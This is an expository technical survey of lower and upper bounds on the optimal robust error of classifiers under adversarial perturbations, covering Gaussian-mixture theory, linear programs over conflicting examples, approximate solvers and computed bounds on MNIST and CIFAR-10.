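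In their existence paper, García Trillos and colleagues show that an optimal Borel classifier exists. Researchers previously knew only that optimal classifiers existed in the larger family, and only for two classes.

It also compares adversaries who may move an input by at most $\varepsilon$ with those limited to strictly less than $\varepsilon$. The optimal errors can differ, for example when two equally likely points have different labels and the budget is exactly half the distance between them. The optimal error is then 1/2 for the first adversary, who can move both points to the midpoint, and 0 for the second, who cannot. The two values agree for all but countably many budgets. Dai and colleagues note that the measurability problems don't arise for finite datasets.

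### Where a classifier needs randomness

With two classes, allowing soft classifiers doesn't lower the optimal error. Suppose a soft classifier gives "pig" a probability of $f(x)$. For any threshold $t$, we can make a deterministic classifier that answers "pig" whenever $f(x)$ is at least $t$. If the adversary can lower the probability for a pig to 0.7 but no further, the soft classifier's worst-case loss on that pig is 0.3. The deterministic classifier fails on it for thresholds between 0.7 and 1, which are 30% of all thresholds. The same holds for airliners, so the soft classifier's robust error is the average of the deterministic classifiers' robust errors. If the soft classifier is optimal, none of those errors can be lower than the average, so almost all of them must equal it. García Trillos and colleagues state that the deterministic classifier is then optimal for almost every $t$.

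The argument fails with three classes, because thresholding each label separately can give a point two labels or none. The gap between the two kinds of classifier can then be large. In this table, all examples are equally likely, and conflicting examples have different labels.

| Conflicts | Optimal error, soft | Optimal error, deterministic |
|---|---|---|
| Two examples that can meet | 1/2 | 1/2 |
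| Three examples, any two can meet but not all three | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Three examples, all can meet at one point | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Five examples in a ring, each can meet only its two neighbours | 1/2 | 3/5 |
| Ten examples, any two can meet but no three | 1/2 | 9/10 |

The last row is possible in the $\ell_2$ norm. Ten points in nine dimensions can all be at distance 1 from one another. With a budget of 0.55, an adversary can move any two of them to the same point, but moving three to the same point requires a budget of at least $1/\sqrt3$, or about 0.58.

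It isn't possible in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, where the balls are boxes with sides parallel to the axes. If every two boxes in a collection overlap, all the boxes share a point, because the same is true of intervals on each axis. So three examples that conflict in pairs always have a three-way conflict, and the case in the second row can't occur. Randomness can still help under $\ell_\infty$, since the ring of five can occur in two dimensions with three classes.

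We can't prove the higher floors in the deterministic column with a fixed plan. Against any fixed plan, choosing the most common label at each point is a best reply, and it is deterministic. The floor from any plan therefore applies equally to soft and deterministic classifiers, and it can't exceed the soft optimum. To prove that deterministic classifiers do worse, we need an argument about which sets of examples one classifier can protect together.

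Most deployed image classifiers are deterministic, so for problems with many classes $V^*$ may be somewhat lower than any robust error they could achieve. The size of the gap depends on how often real images conflict in these patterns.

### Whether "every classifier" is too generous

A lower bound on robust error that holds for every measurable classifier also holds for neural networks. But it may be far below the lowest error they can reach, because training does not search over all measurable functions.

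The gap can be large for a simple family of classifiers. Suppose pigs are at $-3$ and 3 on a number line and an airliner is at 0, all equally likely, and the adversary has a budget of 1. The balls of radius 1 around these points don't overlap, so $V^*$ is zero. But a classifier that can only split the line at one point gets at least one of the three examples wrong, so the optimal error for that family is 1/3. No plan for the adversary in the full problem can give a lower bound above zero, because every such bound is at most $V^*$.

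Neural networks are much more flexible than a single split, so this obstacle is unlikely to matter for them. Still, the optimal classifier for a finite dataset is close to a lookup table. For each new input, it finds the stored examples within $\varepsilon$ and reads off their values of $q$. If there are none, it can give any answer. A network has to do the same with a fixed number of weights.

The obstacle can also be computational. Bhagoji and colleagues cite a result by Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn that, for some classification tasks, no efficient algorithm that accesses the data only through statistical summaries can learn a robust classifier. On such a task, $V^*$ could be low yet unachievable with a realistic amount of computing power.

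One could instead look for the optimum within a chosen family of networks. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) studies a game of this kind, in which the first player may draw a classifier at random from a parametrised family. Pydi and Jog report that it proves that an equilibrium exists for such randomised classifiers. The minimum error for one family would be at least $V^*$ and more relevant to people who use that family. But it would not apply to other architectures, and computing it would mean optimising over network weights, which the linear program avoids.

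## The exact optimum for two Gaussian classes

For a finite list of examples, we can compute $V^*$ with a linear program. A formula for $V^*$ is rarely available for continuous distributions, but Bhagoji and colleagues derived one for two classes with overlapping Gaussian distributions. In this model we can calculate the lowest possible robust error, write down a classifier that reaches it, and see how much ordinary accuracy it loses.

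### The theorem and its proof

Suppose pigs and airliners are equally common and each input is a list of $d$ numbers. Inputs for pigs have mean $\mu$, and inputs for airliners have mean $-\mu$. Both classes have Gaussian noise with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. If $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix, each number has independent noise with standard deviation 1.

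Write $Q(t)$ for the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $t$, and $\|v\|_\Sigma=\sqrt{v^{T}\Sigma^{-1}v}$ for the length of $v$ in units of the noise. Without an adversary, the lowest possible error is $Q(\|\mu\|_\Sigma)$. With a budget of $\varepsilon$ in any norm, it is

$$V^* = Q(\alpha^*), \qquad \alpha^* = \min_{\|z\|\le\varepsilon}\|\mu-z\|_\Sigma .$$

The minimisation is convex, so standard software can solve it even when $d$ is large.

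The proof uses a plan for the adversary and a classifier that give matching bounds on $V^*$. The plan moves every pig by $-z$ and every airliner by $+z$, where $z$ is fixed and within the budget. The moved classes are still Gaussian, with means $\mu-z$ and $-(\mu-z)$, so no classifier has an error below $Q(\|\mu-z\|_\Sigma)$ on them. Like any fixed plan, this one gives a lower bound on $V^*$. The bound is largest for the shift $z^*$ that brings the two means closest together, which gives $V^*\ge Q(\alpha^*)$.

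For the other direction, take a linear classifier, which answers "pig" when the score $w\cdot x$ is positive. For pigs, this score is normal with mean $w\cdot\mu$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{w^{T}\Sigma w}$. The adversary can lower it by at most $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$, where $\|w\|_*$ is the largest value of $w\cdot z$ over all $z$ of size 1. Airliners are the mirror image, so the classifier's robust error is exactly

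$$R(w)=Q\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\mu-\varepsilon\|w\|_*}{\sqrt{w^{T}\Sigma w}}\right).$$

We choose $w=\Sigma^{-1}(\mu-z^*)$. Because $z^*$ is the permitted shift closest to $\mu$, no other permitted shift lowers the score by more, so $\varepsilon\|w\|_*=w\cdot z^*$. The numerator is then $w\cdot(\mu-z^*)=(\alpha^*)^2$ and the denominator is $\alpha^*$, so the robust error is $Q(\alpha^*)$, which equals the lower bound. If the budget is large enough to make the two classes coincide, $\alpha^*$ is 0, and a constant classifier achieves the lower bound of 1/2.

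The adversary applies the same perturbation to every input with a given label. It would gain nothing against the best classifier by tailoring the perturbation to each input.

### An $\ell_2$ adversary

Suppose $\Sigma$ is the identity, $\mu$ has length 2, and the adversary has an $\ell_2$ budget of 1. The best shift is along $\mu$ and halves it, so $\alpha^*=1$. The lowest possible error rises from $Q(2)=2.3\%$ without an adversary to $Q(1)=15.9\%$ with one. At a budget of 2, it reaches 50%.

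The same classifier is optimal at every budget below 2. It labels an input "pig" when $\mu\cdot x$ is positive, which is also the best rule for unaltered inputs. Robustness therefore doesn't reduce clean accuracy here, but the robust error is still almost seven times the clean error. According to *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024), the optimal robust classifier in one dimension is essentially unique exactly when the budget is below half the distance between the means.

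### An $\ell_\infty$ adversary

Suppose the covariance is still the identity, but $\mu$ has one coordinate of 1.5 and ninety-nine of 0.1. An $\ell_\infty$ adversary with a budget of $\varepsilon = 0.1$ can shift every coordinate by 0.1 at once. Bhagoji and colleagues show that the optimal adversary for this norm shrinks each coordinate of the mean towards zero by $\varepsilon$, stopping at zero. This leaves a mean of 1.4 in the large coordinate and zero in all the others.

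| Classifier | Coordinates it uses | Clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for unaltered inputs | all 100 | $Q(1.8)=3.6\%$ | $Q(1.17)=12.2\%$ |
| Best under attack | only the large one | $Q(1.5)=6.7\%$ | $Q(1.4)=8.1\%$ |

Each small coordinate is weak evidence, but together they lower the clean error from 6.7% to 3.6%. The clean-optimal rule weights each coordinate by its mean, so its average score for a pig is $1.5^2+99\times0.1^2=3.24$. The adversary can lower that score by $0.1\times(1.5+9.9)=1.14$, of which 0.99 comes from the small coordinates. This cancels their entire contribution to the average score but leaves their noise, so the robust-optimal rule ignores them.

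No classifier can achieve a robust error below 8.1% under this attack, so training can reduce the clean-optimal rule's robust error by at most 4.1 points. Achieving that full reduction lowers clean accuracy by 3.1 points.

Problems with the same clean error can have very different values of $V^*$. Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, compare two mean vectors of length 6 under an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $6/\sqrt d$. Both give a clean error of about one in a billion. With 10,000 coordinates, the budget is 0.06. If every coordinate of the mean is 0.06, the adversary can erase the mean completely and $V^*$ is 1/2. If one coordinate is 6 and the rest are 0, $V^*$ is below one in a hundred million.

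### When accuracy and robustness conflict

The two goals agree when the most damaging shift leaves the best classification direction unchanged. Bhagoji and colleagues point out that this happens for every budget when the adversary's norm has the same shape as the noise, as in the $\ell_2$ example. In *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification*, Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban (2021) prove that, for an $\ell_\infty$ adversary and independent noise, it happens only if all the non-zero coordinates of $\mu$ have the same absolute value and that value is at least $\varepsilon$. Real data would hardly ever be so symmetrical, so the two goals usually conflict to some degree.

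An $\ell_2$ adversary also creates a conflict if some coordinates are noisier than others. The clean-optimal weights $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$ rely heavily on low-noise coordinates, even if their means are small and easy to erase. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) gives the robust-optimal weights as $(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu$, where $\tau$ grows with the budget. These weights would be optimal for clean data with extra noise of variance $\tau$ in every coordinate, so they rely less on the low-noise coordinates.

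Unequal class sizes create a conflict between standard and robust accuracy, even with identity covariance and an $\ell_2$ adversary. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, prove that a linear rule is still optimal, because among sets of equal Gaussian probability, half-spaces gain the least when enlarged by a fixed distance. But the adversary effectively brings the means closer together, which weakens the evidence in each input and makes the difference in class sizes matter more. The best threshold therefore moves towards the rarer class.

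They illustrate this with a mean of length 1, a budget of 0.5 and pigs making up 20% of the data. Their formulas give the clean-optimal rule a clean error of 11.2% and a robust error of 20.8%, slightly worse than the 20% robust error from always answering "airliner". The robust-optimal rule has a clean error of 13.7% and a robust error of 18.6%.

Class imbalance normally makes classification easier, but Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues found that it can raise the clean error of the robust-optimal rule. In the same model with a budget of 0.8, that error rises from 15.9% with equal classes to 21.5% when pigs make up 40% of the examples.

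With three classes, the best robust rule may never predict one of them. Suppose the classes have means of $-1$, 0 and 1 on a line, and the middle class makes up 30% of the data and the other two 35% each. The clean-optimal rule assigns the interval from about $-0.35$ to 0.35 to the middle class. An adversary with a budget of 0.4 can push every point out of that interval, so the rule classifies no middle-class example robustly, and its robust error is 58%. A rule that never predicts the middle class has a robust error of 49%. Dobriban and colleagues show that a slight change in the class proportions can make the best rule of this type switch from never predicting the middle class to assigning it a wide interval.

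These conflicts often reduce clean accuracy only slightly when the budget is small. For equal classes and an $\ell_\infty$ adversary, Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues prove that the loss of clean accuracy is at worst proportional to $\varepsilon^2$ for small budgets. In the hundred-coordinate example, halving the budget to 0.05 reduces the loss from 3.1 points to 0.5. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) prove a related result beyond Gaussians in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*. They show that optimal robust classifiers stay within a distance of order $\varepsilon$ or $\sqrt\varepsilon$ of the clean-optimal classifier, depending on how regular the clean-optimal classifier is. This limits how far the boundary moves, but not how many examples lie between the two boundaries.

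### Learning the classifier from samples

The results so far assume that $\mu$ is known. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, asked how many labelled examples it takes to learn a good rule when it is not. In their model, $\mu$ has length about $\sqrt d$ and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ of at most a constant times $d^{1/4}$. A single example is then enough for a clean error of 1%. For a robust error of 1% against an $\ell_\infty$ adversary with a fixed budget $\varepsilon$ of at most 1/4, it is enough to have a number of examples proportional to $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$. They also proved that when the coordinates of $\mu$ are drawn from a standard normal distribution and $\sigma$ is of order $d^{1/4}$, every learning algorithm with fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples has an expected robust error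 of almost 1/2.

Bhagoji and colleagues closed the gap between these two rates by calculating the best possible error exactly. After $n$ examples, the learner has a best estimate $\hat\mu$ of the mean and expects new pigs to scatter around it. This is the problem already solved, with $\hat\mu$ in place of $\mu$, so the lowest expected error for any learner is the average of $Q(\alpha^*(\hat\mu))$ over possible training sets. (Their formula omits a little extra noise from the remaining uncertainty about $\mu$, which is negligible when $\sigma$ is large.) The bound of Schmidt and colleagues counts only the training sets for which every coordinate of $\hat\mu$ is within $\varepsilon$ of zero, so that the adversary can erase all of $\hat\mu$, and leaves out those for which the adversary can erase most of it.

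The difference can be large. With 10,000 coordinates, noise of standard deviation 5, a budget of 0.25 and a single training example, the best clean error is about 0.006%. The older bound on the robust error is practically zero, because some coordinates of $\hat\mu$ almost certainly exceed 0.25. The exact calculation, which includes the extra noise, gives about 14%. With three examples the robust error falls below 0.1%, so little extra data is needed here. In this model, the amount needed grows with the square root of the dimension divided by the dimension's logarithm.

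The choice of learning rule also matters. Schmidt and colleagues set the weights to the average of the examples, with signs flipped for airliners. With one example in the case above, that rule has a robust error of about 53%. Dan and colleagues note that with unlimited data it converges to the clean-optimal rule, so its robust error in the hundred-coordinate example would stay at 12.2%. They instead estimate the mean and covariance and solve the convex problem for those estimates. The gap between this rule's robust error and $V^*$ shrinks roughly in proportion to $e^{-(\alpha^*)^2/2}\,d/n$, and they prove that no method can do substantially better in the worst case. Unlike the other two results, theirs assumes nothing about how $\mu$ was drawn.

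Adversarial training can also find the optimum in this model. Kumano studies linear transformers, simplified versions of the networks behind language models, that train on many Gaussian tasks and then receive clean examples of a new one. A deep enough network approaches $V^*$ on the new task as the number of examples grows if it was trained adversarially, but not if it was trained in the standard way, even with unlimited data.

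### What the model can say about images

The Gaussian model proves that a robust error well above the clean error can come from the data rather than the training method. In the $\ell_2$ example, even a perfect method would have 2.3% clean error and 15.9% robust error.

The numbers from the Gaussian model don't transfer to photographs. Gaussian classes always overlap, so $V^*$ is above zero at every budget. Image classes may have gaps between them, and Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues cite evidence from Yang and colleagues that, on common image benchmarks, the gaps are wide enough for one classifier to be optimal for both clean and attacked inputs. In that case, something else would cause robust networks to lose clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, such as too little data or imperfect training.

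Schmidt and colleagues argue that their lower bound carries over to any more complicated problem that can simulate the Gaussian one. This is correct, but it is hard to tell whether image classification can. The details of the data matter a great deal. In their second model, every coordinate is either $-1$ or 1, and rounding each number to the nearer of the two undoes any $\ell_\infty$ change smaller than 1. With this rounding, one example is enough for robust accuracy too. A similar thresholding step greatly reduced the data needed on MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

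The theorem also requires the adversary's allowed perturbations to form a convex set, which rules out an adversary who may change a few coordinates by any amount. For that case, *Robust Classification Under $\ell_0$ Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model* (2021) derives a lower bound on robust error from an attack that replaces the chosen coordinates with random values carrying no information about the label. Pydi and Jog solve some other one-dimensional cases, including Gaussian classes with unequal variances, uniform classes and triangular classes. All of these solutions require a formula for the data distribution, which nobody has for photographs.

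## Lower bounds computed on image datasets

We have no formula for the distribution of photographs, but we can measure the distances between the photographs in a dataset. If we treat the dataset as the whole distribution, the linear program for conflicts gives the lowest robust error that any classifier could have on its $n$ images. We call this the empirical value, $V_n$. It describes only those images, and any conclusion about new ones needs a separate argument.

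### Threes against sevens

Bhagoji and colleagues computed $V_n$ on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, which has 70,000 greyscale pictures of clothing in the same format as MNIST. From each dataset they took 2,000 training images of class 3 and 2,000 of class 7. These classes are the digits 3 and 7 in MNIST, dresses and sneakers in Fashion-MNIST, and cats and horses in CIFAR-10.

They first measured the four million distances between images of different classes and counted two images as conflicting if the distance was at most $2\varepsilon$. The midpoint of two images is also a valid image, since the average of two pixel values between 0 and 1 is between 0 and 1. A standard algorithm then paired each image with one from the other class so that as many pairs as possible conflicted. With 4,000 images, 400 conflicting pairs would give $V_n=400/4000$, or 10%.

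For comparison, they trained networks against PGD and attacked them on the same images. Without an attack, the networks were 99.9% accurate on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 97% accurate on CIFAR-10. Under an $\ell_2$ attack, their errors were higher than $V_n$, and the gap grew with the budget. Training did not converge for budgets above 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10.

Bhagoji and colleagues suggest that training fails because the attack moves a large share of the images close to the decision boundary. That may be right for MNIST, but it explains CIFAR-10 poorly. Dai and colleagues later computed a $V_n$ of 0 for the full ten-class CIFAR-10 training set at a budget of 2, so an essentially perfect classifier for the cats and horses existed at a budget of 1.5, but training did not find it.

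### Searching for conflicts among many classes

With more than two classes, the linear program also needs the conflicts among three or more images. García Trillos and colleagues find these in order of size, starting with single images and then listing all conflicting pairs. Two pairs that share an image give a candidate triple, and they check whether the adversary can move all three images to one point. Two triples that share two images give a candidate group of four, and so on. At small budgets few pairs conflict, so the search skips almost all possible groups.

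The check is easy in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. A group conflicts if, at every pixel, its largest and smallest values differ by at most $2\varepsilon$. In the $\ell_2$ norm, the smallest ball that contains the images must have a radius of at most $\varepsilon$. Dai and colleagues compute this radius from distances alone. Let $D_{ij}$ be the squared distance between images $i$ and $j$. If all the images are needed to fix the ball, its radius $r$ satisfies

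$$r^2=\frac{1}{2\,\mathbf 1^{T}D^{-1}\mathbf 1},$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones. For three images at distance 1 from one another, every row of $D$ adds up to 2, so $D^{-1}\mathbf 1$ has three entries of 1/2 and $r=1/\sqrt3\approx0.58$.

García Trillos and colleagues then solve the adversary's side of the linear program. In their version, the weights of the conflicts containing an image must add up to exactly that image's probability.

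### Ignoring the larger conflicts

The number of conflicts grows rapidly with the budget, so both research groups ignore those that involve more than $L$ classes, where $L$ is usually 2, 3 or 4. This truncation keeps the bound valid because ignoring a conflict cannot raise it. Dai and colleagues show that the truncated bound is the value of an easier game, in which the adversary must also give the classifier a list of $L$ classes that includes the right one. The classifier can ignore the list, so the list cannot raise the error.

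García Trillos and colleagues also prove a limit on how much truncation can lose. Take an optimal plan and replace each group of $k>L$ images with its subgroups of size $L$, in equal shares. This multiplies the group's weight by $k/L$. If $\Lambda_k$ is the total weight of groups of size $k$ in the optimal plan and $V_n^{(L)}$ is the truncated value, then

$$V_n-V_n^{(L)}\;\le\;\sum_{k>L}\Big(\frac kL-1\Big)\Lambda_k .$$

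Three equally likely images that can all be perturbed to the same point attain this limit. The optimal plan gives the triple a weight of 1/3, so truncating to pairs lowers the value by at most $\tfrac12\times\tfrac13=\tfrac16$. The value falls by exactly that much, from 2/3 to 1/2.

The loss on real images is usually much smaller. García Trillos and colleagues took 100 images from each of the ten classes in MNIST and CIFAR-10, using both the $\ell_2$ and the $\ell_\infty$ norm. The bounds from pairs and from triples were nearly identical when they were below 0.3. In a smaller test, with 50 images from each of four classes, they could include every conflict. Pairs alone gave the exact value in almost every case up to about 0.3. Above that, some differences appeared, especially in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. This makes sense, since in that norm any three images that conflict in pairs also conflict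 as a triple, and truncation to pairs discards all of these triples.

Dai and colleagues found the same pattern in much larger computations. On the full CIFAR-10 training set, an $\ell_2$ budget of 3 produced about 3 million conflicts of size three and 10 million of size four, but including them did not change the bound. At a budget of 4, there were about a hundred times as many larger conflicts as pairs, and including them still had no noticeable effect.

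Part of the reason is that a program containing only pairs always has an optimal solution in which every $q_v$, the classifier's probability of being right about image $v$ under attack, is 0, 1/2 or 1. A triple adds the requirement that three of these numbers sum to at most 1, which the pair conditions already guarantee unless all three are 1/2. At small budgets, Dai and colleagues found almost no change in the $q_v$ when they added triples. Triples began to raise the bound only at budgets where the pair-only solution gave many images a value of 1/2.

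The number of conflicts is also a poor guide to the error they force. If a nearly blank picture of a ship is within $2\varepsilon$ of a thousand pictures from other classes, it creates a thousand conflicts, but a classifier can resolve them all by getting only the ship wrong. A few unusual images like this probably account for many of the conflicts in CIFAR-10.

### A ceiling for the same dataset

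A truncated bound might still be far below $V_n$, and a bound from the other side can show whether it is. A hard classifier can protect any set of images in which no two conflict. Dai and colleagues prove that a large set of this kind exists by generalising the Caro–Wei theorem from graph theory. Give each image $v$ a weight $w_v$, and draw images repeatedly with probabilities proportional to the weights. Keep an image if it comes up before every image that conflicts with it. Two conflicting images can't both come first, so the kept images have no conflicts among them. Averaging over all possible draws shows that at least one such set has a total probability of at least

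$$\sum_{v:\,w_v>0} p_v\,\frac{w_v}{w_v+\sum_{u\sim v}w_u},$$

where $u\sim v$ means that $u$ and $v$ conflict. One minus this sum is therefore an upper bound on $V_n$.

In the earlier example of three pigs and three airliners on a number line, $V_n$ was 1/3. With equal weights, the formula gives an upper bound of 0.39. It gives exactly 1/3 if only the four examples that an optimal classifier protects have positive weight. Dai and colleagues took their weights from the solution of the pair-only program, which works in much the same way.

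For ten classes and small budgets, this upper bound is almost equal to the truncated lower bound, so $V_n$ is known quite precisely. The upper bound rises sharply from a budget of about 3.0 on MNIST and 4.5 on CIFAR-10, and $V_n$ is known less precisely beyond those points. Because the upper bound comes from a hard classifier, the small gap between the bounds also shows that randomizing predictions would reduce the error very little on these images at small budgets.

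These are the times that Dai and colleagues report for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 4:

| Computation | Time |
|---|---|
| Lower bound from pairs of images | 188 seconds |
| Lower bound from groups of up to three | 10,414 seconds |
| Lower bound from groups of up to four | unfinished after a day |
| Lower bound from pairs of classes | 328 seconds |
| Caro–Wei upper bound | 192 seconds |

The bound from pairs of classes uses the exact optimal error for each of the 45 two-class problems. It is much looser because the adversary must decide how often to confuse each class with each of the others before seeing the image. In these experiments, it took longer to compute than the pair-of-images bound because the 45 problems ran one after another, but it remained feasible at larger budgets than the other lower bounds. The optimal error is much higher for a few pairs of classes than for the rest. In MNIST,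 these pairs are fours and nines, and sevens and nines. In CIFAR-10, birds and deer are the hardest pair to separate.

With only three classes, Dai and colleagues could compute $V_n$ exactly. The results for the digits 1, 4 and 7 are as follows:

| $\ell_2$ budget | All training images | 1,000 training images per class | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45% | 0.20% | 0.25% |
| 2.5 | 2.60% | 1.93% | 1.49% |
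| 3 | 10.98% | 8.77% | 7.73% |
| 3.5 | 25.87% | 22.83% | 21.81% |
| 4 | – | 40.83% | 39.87% |

The unavoidable error is negligible at a budget of 2 and exceeds a fifth at 3.5.

### Approximate solvers

At larger budgets even the truncated linear program becomes too big. García Trillos and colleagues therefore adapted the Sinkhorn algorithm, a popular method for approximate optimal transport. It adds a term to the objective that favours spreading weight over many conflicts, with a strength of $\eta$. The optimal weight of a conflict $c$ then has the form

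$$w(c)=\exp\!\Big(\frac{\sum_{i\in c}g_i-1}{\eta}\Big),$$

so the algorithm needs to find only one number $g_i$ for each image. All of these numbers start at zero. At each step the algorithm picks the class whose weights are furthest from matching the images' probabilities and adjusts its $g_i$ until they match. This disturbs the other classes, so it repeats the process until the total mismatch is small.

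In their experiments, the Sinkhorn bounds were always lower than those from the linear program, but fairly close. The method also worked at budgets where the linear program took too long. A smaller $\eta$ brings the answer closer to the optimum but can cause numerical problems, and they typically use about 0.01. The running time still grows in proportion to the number of conflicts, so truncation is still necessary.

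If the algorithm stops early, its weights may not yet describe a plan that the adversary could carry out. Suppose that a pig and an airliner conflict and each has probability 1/2, so that $V_n$ is 1/2. If the algorithm stops with a weight of 0.4 on the pair and nothing elsewhere, subtracting the total from 1 gives 0.6, which is too high to be a lower bound on $V_n$. García Trillos and colleagues repair such plans with a rounding step that scales down weights that use more than an image's probability and assigns any unused probability to single images. Here it adds 0.1 for the pig alone and 0.1 for the airliner alone. The total becomes 0.6, which proves that $V_n$ is at least 0.4.

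They say that people who want only the bound can skip the rounding because it hardly changes the number. Skipping it is reasonable near convergence, but without rounding the number is an estimate rather than a proven bound.

*Genetic Column Generation for Computing Lower Bounds for Adversarial Classification* (Penka, 2024) avoids both truncation and listing every conflict. The method relies on the fact that the linear program for $n$ images has an optimal plan that uses at most $n$ conflicts, however many exist. It first solves a small program that contains only single images. It then makes new candidates from the conflicts in the current plan, by adding an image from another class or swapping one image for another. It adds the candidates that fit inside a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ to the program and solves it again. Every round gives a valid bound, as truncation does, and the bound never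 falls from one round to the next, but the search may stall before it reaches $V_n$.

Penka tested the method on 1,000 artificial points in ten overlapping classes, with nearly 10 million conflicts at the largest budget. The genetic search always came within 1% of the exact value in five minutes or less. Penka also tested the method on 3,000 test images from 30 classes of CIFAR-100. Listing every conflict at an $\ell_2$ budget of 5.4 took about 45 minutes, and the largest conflicts involved 11 classes. The genetic search again came within 1% wherever an exact value was available. At larger budgets it still produced lower bounds but did not converge.

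Penka expects truncation to underestimate $V_n$ significantly on this data, but does not report a truncated bound. Dai and colleagues found that triples made no difference on the CIFAR-100 training set. Both could be right, since truncation matters more at larger budgets.

Penka also studies an adversary who has no fixed budget but incurs a penalty proportional to the squared distance of each move. Here the dual solution shows which new conflicts would improve the plan, so the search converges much faster. But the results are for a different game and do not bound $V_n$ at any particular $\varepsilon$.

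These methods differ in what their output proves when the computation stops early:

| Output | What it proves about $V_n$ |
|---|---|
| Any matching between two classes | lower bound |
| Truncated linear program, with weights that match every image's probability | lower bound |
| Sinkhorn weights before rounding | nothing |
| Sinkhorn weights after rounding | lower bound |
| Any round of column generation, for a fixed budget | lower bound |
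| Caro–Wei formula, with any weights | upper bound |

### Where the gap comes from

A network's attacked error is usually far above the computed bound. Let $A(f)$ be the attacked error of a network $f$, $R(f)$ its robust error, $\mathcal F$ the set of networks with the same architecture, and $D$ the computed lower bound, all for the same images. Then

$$A(f)-D=\underbrace{\Big[\inf_{g\in\mathcal F}R(g)-V_n\Big]}_{\text{architecture}}+\underbrace{\Big[R(f)-\inf_{g\in\mathcal F}R(g)\Big]}_{\text{training}}+\underbrace{\big[V_n-D\big]}_{\text{slack in the bound}}-\underbrace{\big[R(f)-A(f)\big]}_{\text{missed by the attack}} .$$

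All four brackets are zero or positive. Suppose a network has an attacked error of 0.30 but a robust error of 0.34. The best network of its design would have a robust error of 0.12, the best possible classifier would have 0.08, and the computed bound is 0.05. The gap of 0.25 is then $0.04+0.22+0.03-0.04$. A weak attack makes the gap look smaller than it is.

The architecture term arises because $V_n$ allows every measurable classifier. Partly for this reason, *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (Kim and Kwon, 2026) calls this version of the problem, which uses the 0-1 loss, a "toy model" of adversarial training. For real networks, nobody knows the lowest error a given architecture could reach, so the architecture and training terms are hard to separate.

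The other two terms are easier to deal with. Dai and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 images from each of three CIFAR-10 classes (planes, birds and ships). They used TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises the network when its predictions change under attack, and attacked the networks on the same images with one of the PGD versions in AutoAttack. At a budget where $V_n$ was close to zero, the error under attack did not get much below 0.6, compared with 0.67 for a classifier that always gives the same answer.

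The bound is tight here because, with three classes, the computation includes every conflict. Any errors the attack missed would make the true gap larger, so the architecture and training terms together account for at least about 60 percentage points.

Training seems the more likely cause of the gap. Dai and colleagues tried three sizes of network, and the larger ones did better only at a budget of 1, the smallest they tested. They also removed the images that even an optimal classifier could not always get right, hoping that training on the rest would be easier. At a budget of 3, this raised the error on the full set of images from 0.57 to 0.64. Neither test is conclusive, since the three networks shared a basic design and a different one might do better. The gap was also much larger than in earlier two-class studies, which Dai and colleagues take as a sign that current methods work less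 well as the number of classes grows.

They also compare $V_n$ with the best certified networks on a public leaderboard. The certified errors on MNIST were 27% at an $\ell_2$ budget of 1.52 and 44% at a budget of 2. On CIFAR-10 they were 60% at a budget of 1 and 80% at 2. Dai and colleagues give the optimal value as 0 in all four cases, although their own three-digit result for MNIST at a budget of 2 is 0.45%. Part of the gap between the certified errors and the optimal values may come from safe images that the verifier could not certify. Part may also come from the networks' errors on new images, because the optimal values are for training images and leaderboards normally use test images.

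### Classes that are too far apart

The main limitation of these bounds is that they are zero at the budgets most researchers use. For an $\ell_\infty$ adversary, Bhagoji and colleagues found that the bound for their MNIST and Fashion-MNIST classes was almost always zero until the budget reached 0.5, where the adversary can turn every image into the same grey square. For cats and horses in CIFAR-10, the bound stayed at zero up to 0.2, or 51/255. They note that defences had worked only up to about 0.1.

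Pydi and Jog compared cats with dogs, which look more alike, and still found a value of zero at a budget of 40/255, so no cat in the dataset is within 80/255 of any dog. At the standard budget of 8/255, two images conflict only if every pixel differs by at most 16/255, and every cat is at least five times that distance from every dog.

We can extend this conclusion to all ten classes by comparing norms. Changing each of 3,072 numbers by at most 8/255 produces a total change with $\ell_2$ length at most $\sqrt{3072}\times 8/255\approx1.74$, so an $\ell_2$ adversary with a budget of 2 can make every change the standard $\ell_\infty$ adversary can. Dai and colleagues put $V_n$ for the whole training set at 0 against this stronger adversary, so it must also be zero, or too small to matter, at 8/255. This fits the evidence from Yang and colleagues that common image classes have wide gaps between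 them.

The $\ell_2$ distance between classes is also a poor predictor of how hard a dataset is for a network. Dai and colleagues measured the distance from each image to the nearest image of another class. The averages for the CIFAR-10 classes range from 8.2 for deer to 10.9 for trucks, so a typical image has no conflicts until the budget is above 4. For MNIST they range from 4.3 for ones to 7.1 for zeros. Digits therefore start to conflict at smaller $\ell_2$ budgets than photographs do, even though digits are much easier for networks to classify robustly.

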